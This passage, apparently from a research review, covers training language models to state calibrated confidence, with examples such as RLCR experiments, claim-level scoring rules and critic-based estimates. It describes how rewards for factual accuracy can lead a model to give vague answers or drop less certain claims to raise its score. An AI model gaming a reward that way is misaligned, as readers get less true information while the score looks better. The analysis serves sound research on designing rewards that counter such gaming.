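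The experiments offer little evidence about vague answers. Damani and colleagues required an exact match on HotpotQA, and the answers to BeyondAIME are whole numbers, so a vague reply couldn't earn credit. An assistant that writes open-ended answers would have to be rewarded for specificity as well as correctness.

Rewards for factual accuracy can also shorten long answers. Suppose a biography contains four claims that each have a 95% chance of being right and six that each have a 70% chance. On average, eight of the ten claims are true. If the reward is the share of true claims, dropping the six less certain ones raises the average reward from 80% to 95%, but the reader gets about four true claims instead of eight.

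Counting true and false claims separately can prevent this. If each true claim earns 1 point and each false one loses 1, a claim with a 70% chance of being right adds 0.4 points on average, so the model should keep it. If a false claim loses 3 points, the same claim subtracts 0.2 on average, and the model should drop it. This applies the answering threshold to each claim. Flagging doubtful claims instead of dropping them would let the reader decide whether to trust them.

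Some questions leave out something essential, so they have no answer to which an assistant could attach a confidence. Letting the assistant ask for the missing information is more useful than forcing it to guess. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should reply "not enough information" with full confidence or speculate with a confidence near zero. "Not enough information" can be a correct answer, and training should reward it differently from an "Unknown" that the model uses to avoid trying.

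### When confidence follows commitment

A model's stated confidence may reflect how firmly it has settled on an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Che and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues that found this pattern, and they warn that it could undermine confidence reports. A confidence threshold would then show wrong answers that the model had become sure of through its own reasoning and withhold right answers it was less sure of.

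In the RLCR experiments, Damani and colleagues also measured confidence without a stated number, using the probability a model trained for correctness assigned to the words of its final answer. These probabilities were much too high, with a calibration error of 0.36, because the model had usually committed to an answer while reasoning. But on HotpotQA they ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidences did, scoring 0.72 against 0.69. A badly inflated confidence can therefore still contain useful information, which a developer might recover by rescaling it. On other question sets the probabilities did worse than the stated confidences, scoring 0.60 against 0.68.

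Reading confidence from inside the model doesn't avoid the problem either. Wu and colleagues tried using the critic, a part of the training system that predicts whether a response will earn a reward. Its calibration error was low on BeyondAIME (0.06) but high on SimpleQA (0.67). The critic's estimate often fell where the solution identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that had caused it.

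Training a model's stated confidence against graded answers should make that confidence depend less on how committed the model is to its answer, because a confident mistake earns less reward than a hesitant one. But Che and colleagues read confidence from the model's activations before it answered, so their successful runs don't test what happens when a model states its confidence after its own reasoning has committed it to an answer.
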